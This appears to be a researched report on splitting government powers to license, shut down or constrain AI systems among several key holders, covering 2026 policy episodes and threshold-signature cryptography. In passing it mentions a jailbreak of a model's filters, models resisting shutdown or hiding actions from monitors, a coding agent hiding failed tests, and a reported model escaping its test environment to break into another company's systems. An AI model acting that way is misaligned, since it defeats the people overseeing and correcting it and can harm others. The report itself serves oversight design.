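# Multi-party authorization and key custody for AI oversight powers

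## What are AI oversight powers, and what does it mean to split them?

Multi-party authorization requires several people or organizations to approve an action before it takes effect. Banks use it to open vaults, armed forces to launch nuclear missiles, and companies to send large payments. Researchers have more recently proposed it for the powers that governments hold, or want to hold, over advanced artificial intelligence. An AI oversight power is an authority's ability to license the development or use of AI, to shut AI systems down, or to set the rules that AI chips enforce. In many of these proposals, a person or office approves an action by signing it cryptographically with a secret key. Key custody covers creating, storing, using, replacing and recovering those keys.

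Such powers are meant to limit the harm that advanced AI might do, and splitting them is meant to limit the harm that the overseer might do with them. An official who can stop any AI service in the country can stop the one that an opponent's campaign relies on, or the one that competes with a friend's company.

### What the powers act on

Developers train a modern AI model by running a very large computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights can be stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. AI chips are the specialized processors that do the computing, both during training and when the finished model answers users. A data center is a building that houses the chips, often thousands of them, with the power and networking they need.

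*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why many proposals target chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, but chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the advanced ones. A government therefore has a much better chance of controlling who gets chips and what those chips do.

### The three powers

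Licensing is the power to decide who may train or release a model. In mid-2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was planning an open launch of its GPT-5.6 model when the US government asked it to start with a small group of partners. On July 8 the news site Axios reported that the Trump administration had approved a broad launch, which the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, said formalized government approval of frontier releases. This approval was in effect a license. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would put the practice into law by requiring approval before an advanced model's release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Licensing can also cover development, before release, as in the Ban Superintelligence Act, reported on in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).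 In June 2026 export controls had much the same effect as revoking a license when they led the developer Anthropic to suspend two models for all users, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

A shutdown power stops a service that is already running. The clearest proposed example is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down altogether. The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, pursuing goals its developer never intended, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage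 through unintended conduct. The company would have to preserve the weights, so the order would halt the service without destroying the model. Congress had not passed the bill by late November, when Lieu was pressing for a vote before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

The power to set chip rules is the least familiar, because the hardware for it does not exist yet. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small security processor that everything going in or out must pass through. The processor could enforce rules, such as one requiring any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation to include particular safety features. Using the power would mean sending out a signed software update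 that, for example, lowers that threshold. Chips might have to install an update about every three months, and a chip that missed one would stop working. The proposal leaves open who could change the rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states (a group large enough to authorize the change).

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and places enforcement built into the chip among the least mature. It cites an estimate that this feature would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough of the chips in use.

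### Keys, signatures and a chip that will not run

"License" has two meanings in this field. An export license or a release permit is a legal document, while an operating license is a small signed file that a chip reads. Without a current operating license, the chip stops or restricts its work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points to a commercial forerunner, Intel On Demand, which sells customers digital licenses that unlock functions already present in their processors.

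The signature on such a file relies on two very large numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps one, the private key, secret and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who wants it. Software uses the message and the private key to compute a digital signature, another number that fits only that message. Anyone with the public key can check the fit, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one with today's computers. A machine that holds only the public key, and no secret, can therefore tell a genuine order from a forged one. Personal computers already do this at startup, when a feature called Secure Boot checks the signature on the machine's basic software and stops the process if the signature is wrong.

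*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) applies the same check to the chip's routine operation. The design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip, and each block controls a simple operation that the chip needs to work. A block starts with an allowance of zero. It generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authorizer. The authorizer signs a license for that number and sends it back, and the block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the allowance goes up. Each operation then lowers it by one, and at zero the block shuts off its part of the chip. Because the random number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old license. The chip stops by itself when licenses stop arriving, so nobody has to get an "off" signal to a chip in a hidden data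 center.

The same design can easily be extended to several key holders. The manufacturer could build five public keys into the chip instead of one and require valid signatures from any three for each license. The chip would reject a license with only two, just as it would reject a forgery. Cryptographers can also split a single key mathematically so that only a group can produce its signature. Sastry and colleagues describe a version where AI chips would begin a job only after every designated party had signed it, and they suggest that government regulators, independent auditors or an international body could hold that control.

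All of this depends heavily on the private keys. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) observe in *Resourced Authority* that a signed license is both the decision and its enforcement. This is convenient, but it means that a thief who copies the signing key gains the whole power without being elected or appointed. Partly for this reason, Petrie recommends requiring signatures from several independent parties. He also lists the opposite risk, that an attacker could destroy every copy of the keys and make the chips permanently useless.

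### Who has to agree, and to what

Officials and engineers use several phrases for involving a second person, and the choice of phrase determines whether one person can still act alone. Under the kill switch bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security makes the finding "in consultation with" the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. If the Director thinks a proposed shutdown is a mistake, the Director can say so, but the Secretary of Homeland Security can still order it. If the bill instead said "with the concurrence of", the finding would require the other officials' consent, and the Director's objection would stop the order.

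A two-person rule usually applies to people carrying out an order that someone else has given. In a US Minuteman missile crew, two officers must both confirm that a launch order is authentic and then turn separate keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. This protects against a rogue or mistaken officer but not against a reckless president, who can give the order alone, because the officers check whether the order is authentic, not whether it is wise. The AI equivalent would be a company requiring two engineers to enter the shutdown command after the Secretary's order arrives.

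A k-of-n rule applies where the order is given. Any k of the n key holders can authorize the act, but fewer cannot. Suppose the three officials in the bill shared the power with a judge and the head of a testing laboratory, and any three of the five could order a shutdown. The Secretary could no longer act alone, but the other members could also stop a service over the Secretary's objection. They could not do that under concurrence, which always requires the Secretary's own decision. A k-of-n rule also lets any n - k + 1 holders, called a blocking group, prevent an authorization by refusing. In this example, any three members could prevent a shutdown. If all five had to agree, any one member could prevent it.

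The literature sometimes blurs these distinctions. Sastry and colleagues compare their shared "start switch" for AI training to permissive action links, the devices that keep a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the correct code, and they describe these devices as requiring several authorized people. But the device checks only the code, not how many people agreed to release it, and in the United States the president alone can authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

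### Splits in law and splits in equipment

Changing "consultation" to "concurrence" in a statute would split the power only in law. An official who ignored the requirement could still send the order, and the company would have to decide immediately whether to comply. Under the kill switch bill, defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. At the maximum fine, a company earning that minimum would owe a full year of that revenue after 25 days. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime and any court review would come later, so most companies would surely obey first and challenge the order afterwards.

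Other legal checks also require an official to justify the act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a July version of another House bill, under which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The order would expire after 45 or 90 days, depending on its type, and the Secretary would bear the burden of defending it at a hearing. Such checks constrain officials where courts are independent and officials obey them, but they still let one person make the initial decision.

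When equipment enforces the split, an order without enough signatures has no effect, so nobody at the company has to be brave enough to refuse it. But a chip can only count signatures, and cannot detect whether a key holder signed under threat or whether three seemingly independent holders all answer to the same boss. People also decide whose public keys go into the chip and who may replace those keys later. If one ministry makes those decisions, it holds the power however many signatures the chip requires. So an equipment-enforced split still needs laws that set out, at the very least, who the key holders are and how they can lose the post.

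### Capture, misuse and paralysis

Splitting a power is meant to prevent capture, in which someone gains control of an authority, or of enough of its key holders, and uses the power for their own ends. If the threat is a single official acting from ambition, panic or a grudge, almost any real requirement for a second person's consent helps. A domestic faction is harder to stop, because a party or movement that controls appointments can fill several of the key-holding offices with its own people. Similarly, a president who can dismiss all five officials who hold keys may in effect control all five keys.

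A foreign state could steal keys, bribe or threaten their holders, or be a legitimate key holder itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025) find the last case especially worrying in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In their scenario, states have agreed on common chip rules that change only with broad consent. One state secretly finds a way to free its own chips from the rules, then withholds its signature from any update that would fix the flaw. The veto meant to protect each state from the others thus lets one state capture the system while the rest remain bound by the rules.

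That scenario shows why adding key holders does not solve every problem. A small group can misuse the power if too few people need to agree, but if too many must agree, one or two of them can block its use entirely by refusing on principle, holding out for payment, or losing their keys. Sastry and colleagues write that shared control makes it harder for a lone actor to do something with enormous consequences for everyone else, but may also concentrate power in every party that holds a veto.

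If key holders must sign a shutdown order, a deadlock among them leaves the AI running. If they must instead keep renewing operating licenses, a deadlock turns the chips off and stops any useful work they were doing. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could accept a license from any one of several major states, so that the chips would shut off only if all of those states refused. This would protect a country well against a rival that wanted to switch off its chips, but it would do very little to stop a government determined to keep its own dangerous project running, since that government could sign its own license.

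## Who can use these powers alone today?

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took two leading AI models offline with a letter he sent to Anthropic on June 12, 2026, relying on an export control law. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a different secretary a power designed for AI shutdowns, and that secretary could also act without anyone else's consent.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was meant for the general public and came with filters that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organizations for defensive security work.

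Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's filters. Amazon's chief executive reportedly alerted federal officials, including the Treasury Secretary, according to Gizmodo. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and Anthropic refused, as Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

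Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It gave Anthropic roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). From then on, the company needed a license before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

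Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. In Axios' *Scoop*, an administration official said that the jailbreak had alarmed the administration and that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

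Anthropic disputed the facts, saying that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and that it turned up minor vulnerabilities other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws, and that every other model Anthropic tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Spencer Fane's lawyers note that more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

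The company also objected to the procedure, but not to the power itself. It said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair process set by statute and based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued much the same in an essay published days before the letter arrived. In the essay, he asked for outside assessment of models and protection against political favoritism.

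Favoritism was a concern. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the export order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had brought it on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Either view could be right. Because the evidence was secret and only one person signed the decision, outsiders had no good way to tell whether it was motivated by security or a grudge.

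### Who had to agree, and who could object

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. They take effect at once, without the public comment period that normally comes before a new regulation.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the order to two legal grounds. The first is a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when an export might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

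Neither fits well. The regulation covers a short list of countries, but the order applied to Canadians as well as Russians. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user never sees the model's weights or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling such use a "release" of technology is a considerable stretch. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

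Rozenshtein was more generous and thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He suggested, among other things, that a model's dangerous answers might themselves be controlled technology. But he was writing on June 15, a day before Bloomberg made the letter public. Lutnick had imposed the license requirement on the models themselves and had not mentioned particular answers, so that theory does not help him much.

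It is hard to establish whether anyone else had to agree. The 2018 act prescribes an interagency process for identifying the emerging technologies to control. On June 18, six days after the shutdown, four House members who work on AI policy, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed it. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also includes the question "who in the administration decides whether access can be restored?"

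Anthropic could protest and negotiate, and a customer could sue, but neither could stop the order on its own. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. Such suits face an unusual obstacle because the U.S. Code exempts most export-control decisions from the general law that requires agencies to take public comment and lets courts review what they do. A court might still hear a claim that the Secretary had acted outside the statute altogether, but that is a narrower complaint than saying he got the facts wrong.

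### How access came back

Lutnick had cut off access by letter, and he restored part of it the same way. His June 26 letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed off. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The order was meant to keep a model from foreigners, but it led to one official deciding which US organizations could use it.

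The order also affected companies that had not received one. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) connects OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6, announced the same day, to the pressure on Anthropic. Only weeks earlier, on June 2, an executive order on AI security had expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing of AI models.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable's users got it back on July 1. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised the government early access to future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep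 its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced their bill, H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. In their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they complain that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June and want the government to have clear authority and a clear process instead.

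Under the bill, the official who gives shutdown orders would also have a large say in who can receive one. The definition of a covered company includes the $500 million revenue threshold, and a covered AI system is one that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update both definitions every year, working through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The bill does list factors to consider in these updates, such as the burden on small businesses.

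The trigger is a finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. Several kinds of covered incident require no harm, including a model hiding an action from a monitor. Read literally, that could include a coding agent that hides a failed test from the software checking its work. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, and could range from suspending particular accounts to a full shutdown.

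The June jailbreak might not qualify, because incidents during structured testing do not count, Amazon's findings came from its own researchers, and nobody reported any damage. The bill also leaves export law unchanged, so a future Commerce Secretary could write the same letter Lutnick did even if Congress passed the Kill Switch Act.

Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Homeland Security Secretary can issue the order and must consult two other officials, but doesn't need their agreement or anyone else's. The cybersecurity agency's director takes part as the Secretary's subordinate. Congress would receive a report on the incident and the order, but the text sets no deadline for the report and doesn't provide for a vote on whether the order should stand.

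A company that objects would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary who issued the order to reconsider it. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary did not reply. The company's model could be off for a week while it waits.

It could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The court's judges are the first people in the process who do not work for the president. The bill sets them no deadline, but it does not appear to prevent them from suspending an order while they consider the case.

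Finally, the Secretary would use audits or on-site inspections to check whether the company had obeyed, and would set the fine if it had not. Besides the $20 million a day for defying an order, the bill allows fines of up to $2 million a day for other violations, such as failing to maintain a working off switch. Before imposing a fine, the Secretary would have to hold a hearing and consider any good-faith effort to comply. This is more process than Anthropic got in June, but nearly all of it would take place inside one department until a case reached court.

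The bill went to committee and was still waiting for a vote in late November.

The FRONTIER Act also leaves the first decision to one person, the Commerce Secretary, but its suspensions expire automatically. A Kill Switch Act order has no expiry date, so a Secretary who ignored every objection would keep the model off until a court intervened. For a company facing a hostile official, an expiry date could matter more than which department issues the order.

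### The case for one accountable official

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that lawmakers are calling for kill switches while it remains dangerously unclear who would activate them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. They explain the strong demand by pointing to a summer of incidents with "rogue" AI, after which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused.

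The Kill Switch Act would give the Homeland Security Secretary sole power to stop a dangerous model. Lieu and Moran argue mainly that the government needs a lawful way to do this, and they do not explain in their announcement why one secretary should hold the power alone. The most obvious reason is speed, because an AI agent that is attacking other companies' computers can do a lot of damage in the hours it takes to find and brief three officials. In July an OpenAI model escaped from its testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Lieu cited such break-ins on August 6 when he urged Congress to pass the bill this year, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

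The other reason is accountability. If one person signs the order, everyone knows whom to question, sue or fire. When five officials share a decision, each can blame the other four, and if they fail to act in time, perhaps nobody is at fault.

The events of June give both arguments some support, but less than one might expect. Lutnick certainly acted fast, and the models were gone three days after they came out. But the need for speed justifies acting alone in the first hours of a shutdown much better than it justifies still doing so on the eighteenth day, after ample time to ask a second person. (This report later discusses how people could share control of an emergency stop without slowing it down.) As for accountability, Lutnick's name was on the letter, but members of Congress still had to ask who was really deciding.

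A concurrence rule might have changed the outcome, depending on whose consent it required. The Treasury Secretary had reportedly heard Amazon's warning himself, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order, so another member of the cabinet might well have signed. The government's own technical experts could have been harder to persuade. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government, later examined Fable's original and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Lutnick had needed their agreement on June 12, he might not have got it. But the center is part of the Commerce Department, so its staff work for him.

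## How does cryptography keep one key holder from acting alone?

A chip can enforce a k-of-n rule by counting signatures made with separate keys. The alternative is to split a single key among the holders, using mathematics that builds on the fact that two points determine a line.

### Splitting a secret

A k-of-n rule quickly becomes impractical with ordinary locks. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, recalls a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of them can open. The smallest solution uses 462 locks, and each scientist carries 252 keys.

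Adi Shamir, a cryptographer then at MIT, used an equation instead of locks. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer, the person who sets up the scheme, picks a random slope, here 3, and hides the secret in the line f(x) = 7 + 3x, whose height at x = 0 is 7. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16, which become 10, 2 and 5, so the three holders receive the points (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5) as their shares. The dealer then deletes the equation.

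Any two points are enough to determine the line. The height changes by 2 - 10 = -8 from the first share to the second, which is the same as 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. The height at x = 0, one step back from x = 1, is therefore 10 - 3 = 7.

Threshold signatures rely on a shortcut called Lagrange interpolation. Each holder's share gets a weight, and the weighted shares add up to the secret. Holder i's weight is the product of j/(j - i) over every other participant j, so it depends on who takes part, not on anyone's share. For holders 1 and 2, the weights are 2 and -1, and 2 × 10 - 1 × 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. For holders 1 and 3, the weights are 7 and 5 (dividing by 2 modulo 11 means multiplying by 6), and 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95, which is also 7 modulo 11.

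One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. The first holder knows only that the line passes through (1, 10). If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10. If it were 4, the slope would be 6, and if it were 10, the slope would be 0. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope, so every secret remains as likely as it was before. (The dealer has to allow a slope of zero. Otherwise the first holder could rule out 10.) A faster computer doesn't help, because the share alone contains no information about the secret.

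Real schemes replace 11 with a prime number dozens of digits long. For a larger quorum, the dealer uses a curve instead of a line. Three points determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a polynomial of degree k - 1. With only k - 1 points, every secret remains possible.

A key split into shares is vulnerable when the holders combine them to use it. Shamir imagined a company whose executives each carry a magnetic card with one share of the company's signing key. A device reads any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs a check and destroys the key. The device stores no secret between uses, but it briefly holds the whole key, and anyone who has tampered with the device can copy it. An office that ran such a device for AI shutdowns could copy the key while the group signed one legitimate order, then sign later orders alone.

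### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signatures avoid that moment. The easiest kind to follow builds on Schnorr signatures, named after the German mathematician Claus Schnorr, and we can use the same small numbers to show how it works.

Let the private key be 7. The public key is 2 to the 7th power modulo 23, which is 13. This calculation is easy. Recovering 7 from 13 is called the discrete logarithm problem. It is trivial with numbers this small but impractical for today's computers at the sizes real systems use. Because 2 to the 11th power is 1 modulo 23, the powers repeat every eleven steps, so arithmetic on private keys is modulo 11, just as it was for the shares.

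To sign a message, the key's owner first picks a random number for one-time use, called a nonce. If the nonce r is 9, the owner publishes R, which is 2 to the 9th power modulo 23, or 6. Next the owner feeds R, the public key and the message into a hash function, which scrambles any input into an unpredictable number of fixed size. Call the result c, and suppose it is 4. Finally the owner computes

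z = r + c × (private key) = 9 + 4 × 7 = 37, which leaves 4 modulo 11.

The signature is the pair R = 6 and z = 4. To check it, a chip recomputes c and tests whether 2 to the power z equals R times the public key to the power c, modulo 23. Both sides come to 16, so the signature is valid. At real key sizes, altering the message would change c, and the two sides would almost certainly differ. The nonce keeps the private key hidden because z combines the two, and an attacker knows neither. If the owner used the same nonce for two messages, an attacker would have two equations in those two unknowns and could solve for the key.

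The formula for z uses only addition and multiplication by public numbers, so several people can each compute a piece of it. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024), also known as RFC 9591, specifies how. It is an informational document from the Internet Research Task Force's cryptography group, not an official internet standard.

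In the first round, each participating holder picks two secret nonces, d and e, and publishes a commitment to each, computed the same way as R. In the second round, a coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of commitments. Each holder hashes these together with the public key to get a "binding factor", ρ, works out the group's R and c, and returns a partial signature:

zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + cλᵢsᵢ

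Here sᵢ is the holder's share of the key and λᵢ is the Lagrange weight. The coordinator adds the partial signatures to get z. The nonce terms add up to r and the weighted shares add up to the private key, so z is the same value that a single holder of the whole key would have computed.

With the earlier numbers, suppose the nonce terms are 3 for the first holder and 6 for the second. The first holder computes 3 + 4 × 2 × 10 = 83, which is 6 modulo 11. The second computes 6 + 4 × (-1) × 2 = -2, which is 9 modulo 11. Their sum is 15, which is 4 modulo 11, the same z as before. Neither holder disclosed a share, and no machine computed the full key, 7.

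The binding factor in FROST blocks an attack on earlier schemes. A dishonest participant could open many signing sessions at once, choose commitments after seeing everyone else's, and combine the honest holders' partial signatures into a signature on a message those holders had never approved. The binding factor ties each partial signature to one message and one list of commitments, so a holder's partial signature on a routine license can't be used to forge a shutdown order.

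The coordinator needs no secrets and could not forge a signature even with the help of k - 1 corrupt holders. However, the coordinator or any holder it selects could stall the signing, because FROST needs every selected participant to follow the protocol. The coordinator can identify a holder who sends a bad partial signature and start again without that person. Under a 3-of-5 rule, one dishonest holder could delay an emergency shutdown but could not prevent it if three of the other holders were willing to sign.

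### Creating the key without a dealer

In Shamir's scheme, the dealer who splits the key sees all of it. Connolly and colleagues allow a trusted dealer but require it to delete the key afterwards, and nobody else can verify the deletion. If a ministry or chip manufacturer deals the shares for an AI oversight power, it may secretly keep the key and be able to use the power alone.

Distributed key generation replaces the single dealer by having every holder deal a small part of the key. Each holder picks a random line and sends every holder the line's height at the recipient's position. Each holder then adds up the values received, including the one from their own line.

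| | Private line | Value for holder 1 | Value for holder 2 | Value for holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1's line | 2 + 5x | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Holder 2's line | 4 + x | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Holder 3's line | 1 + 8x | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Total, modulo 11 | 7 + 3x | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The totals are the same three shares as before, and they lie on the line 7 + 3x, which no one has seen. The secret is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, but each holder knows only one of those three numbers. To get the public key, each holder publishes 2 raised to the power of their own number, and the holders multiply the results (4, 16 and 2) to get 13 modulo 23.

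A dishonest holder could send values that don't lie on a single line, which would leave the group with inconsistent shares. To prevent this, each holder also publishes a commitment to the slope of their line, and the others check the values they receive against the commitments. The first holder publishes 4 for the starting number and 9 for the slope, then sends the value 7 for position 1. That value passes the check because 2^7 = 128 and 4 × 9 = 36 both equal 13 modulo 23.

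This procedure keeps the key secret as long as fewer than k holders pool what they know. The FROST specification does not prescribe a method for it, so builders of a real system would have to choose one and have experts review it separately.

### Stolen shares and departing holders

A thief might steal one share this year and another the next. Shamir pointed out that the group can defend against this by changing the shares without changing the secret, and Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung developed the idea further in 1991. The holders jointly create a random line whose height is 0 at x = 0, such as 4x, and each holder adds the line's height at their own x to their share. Working modulo 11, the shares 10, 2 and 5 at x = 1, 2 and 3 become 3, 10 and 6.

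If the thief has the first holder's old share, 10, and the second holder's new share, also 10, combining them gives 2 × 10 - 10 = 10 instead of the real secret, 7. The thief now has to steal a full quorum of shares between one refresh and the next. Refreshing the shares doesn't change the secret, so the public key stays the same and the chips need no update.

Replacing a key holder works in much the same way. Each holder in a quorum of the current group splits their share among the members of the new group. Each new member then uses Lagrange weights to combine the pieces they receive into a fresh share of the same key. The new group can have a different size or threshold.

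But refreshing the remaining shares does not stop old shares from being combined with one another. In Shamir's example, a departing executive's share is gone only once he has made it inaccessible even to himself. If an election replaces three of five officials under a 3-of-5 rule, and all three have kept copies of their shares, they can keep signing valid orders as private citizens. The only sure remedy is to create a new key and update every chip to reject the old one.

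Hardware security modules reduce the risk. Each is a hardened device that creates a key or share inside itself, signs on request and, if properly configured, never releases the secret. Many models erase the secret if someone opens the case. A departing official hands back a device instead of promising to delete a file. The protection depends on the manufacturer, and if all five holders buy the same model, one flaw could expose all five shares.

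Some organizations instead keep the whole key in one module and set it to sign only when several people insert smart cards. This is much easier to run, but only the module's software enforces the requirement for several people. Anyone who can change that software, or who built a back door into it, can sign without the cards. Separate modules held by different parties are much safer for a power that a government might want to seize.

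### One joint signature or several separate ones

In a multisignature scheme, the chip counts separate signatures. Each holder creates an ordinary key independently, so the scheme needs no dealer or joint ceremony. FROST instead produces one signature that looks as if it came from a single signer, so a chip with an ordinary signature checker can accept it. This saves a little space and lets the group replace members without changing the chips.

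The same convenience makes a threshold signature harder to audit, because the chip cannot determine which holders signed or how many. The group could secretly move from a 3-of-5 rule to a 2-of-5 rule, or hand the whole key to one minister, and every chip would still accept the signatures. Three holders of ordinary keys could also give their keys to a minister, but each order would still carry signatures from those three keys, which the holders would have to explain.

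The coordinator could keep a log of partial signatures, but a corrupt quorum could falsify it. Two points determine the whole line, so holders 1 and 2 can work out that holder 3's share is 5 and produce partial signatures in holder 3's name. If each holder had a separate key, holders 1 and 2 could not frame holder 3 this way.

Judges who authorize the shutdown of a powerful company's model may be safer if nobody outside the group knows how each of them voted. But for most oversight powers, the public has a strong interest in knowing who approved an order, which favors multisignatures. Multisignatures also suit Petrie's design for AI chips.

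### Two states and one court

A plain k-of-n rule treats every holder alike, but a treaty might require two of three states and one of two courts to approve an order. With multisignatures, the chip checks for at least two valid signatures from the list of states and at least one from the list of courts.

Applying the same rule to a split key requires nested thresholds. The secret 7 is first split into two parts that add up to it, one of them chosen at random, say 4 for the states and 3 for the courts. The states share their 4 using a new line, 4 + 6x (mod 11), which gives them 10, 5 and 0, and each court gets the number 3. Any two states can supply the 4, and either court can supply the 3. Without a court, all three states together have only the 4, so the full secret could still be any value. In a real system, the holders would sign with these pieces and never reassemble them. The FROST specification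 covers only a single threshold, so a nested version would need its own specification and security proof.

Shamir suggested a simpler way to treat holders unequally: give some of them more shares. In a company where any three shares can sign a check, the president might hold three, each vice-president two and every other executive one. This method cannot express the treaty rule, because a court would need both more shares than a state and fewer. Two states and one court must be enough while three states are not, so a court must hold more shares than a state. But one state and two courts must not be enough, so a state must also hold more shares than a court.

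### What a valid signature proves

A valid threshold signature shows that someone used at least k shares of the key, assuming that the algorithm is sound and nobody kept a copy of the whole key. The security proofs apply only when an attacker controls fewer than k holders, so the cryptography gives no protection against an attacker who gains control of k or more.

A valid signature also does not prove that the holders signed freely or decided wisely. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message rather than sign whatever arrives. Even careful signers can approve the wrong message if a compromised screen shows them a false version of what they are signing.

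### When the algorithm breaks

All these methods protect private keys, but anyone can read the public key. If an attacker found a way to compute the private key from it, they could sign without any of the key holders. A large enough quantum computer could do this to FROST, whose specification explicitly disclaims security against one. Shamir's original scheme would remain secure because a single share contains no information about the secret, but it doesn't produce the signature a chip needs to check.

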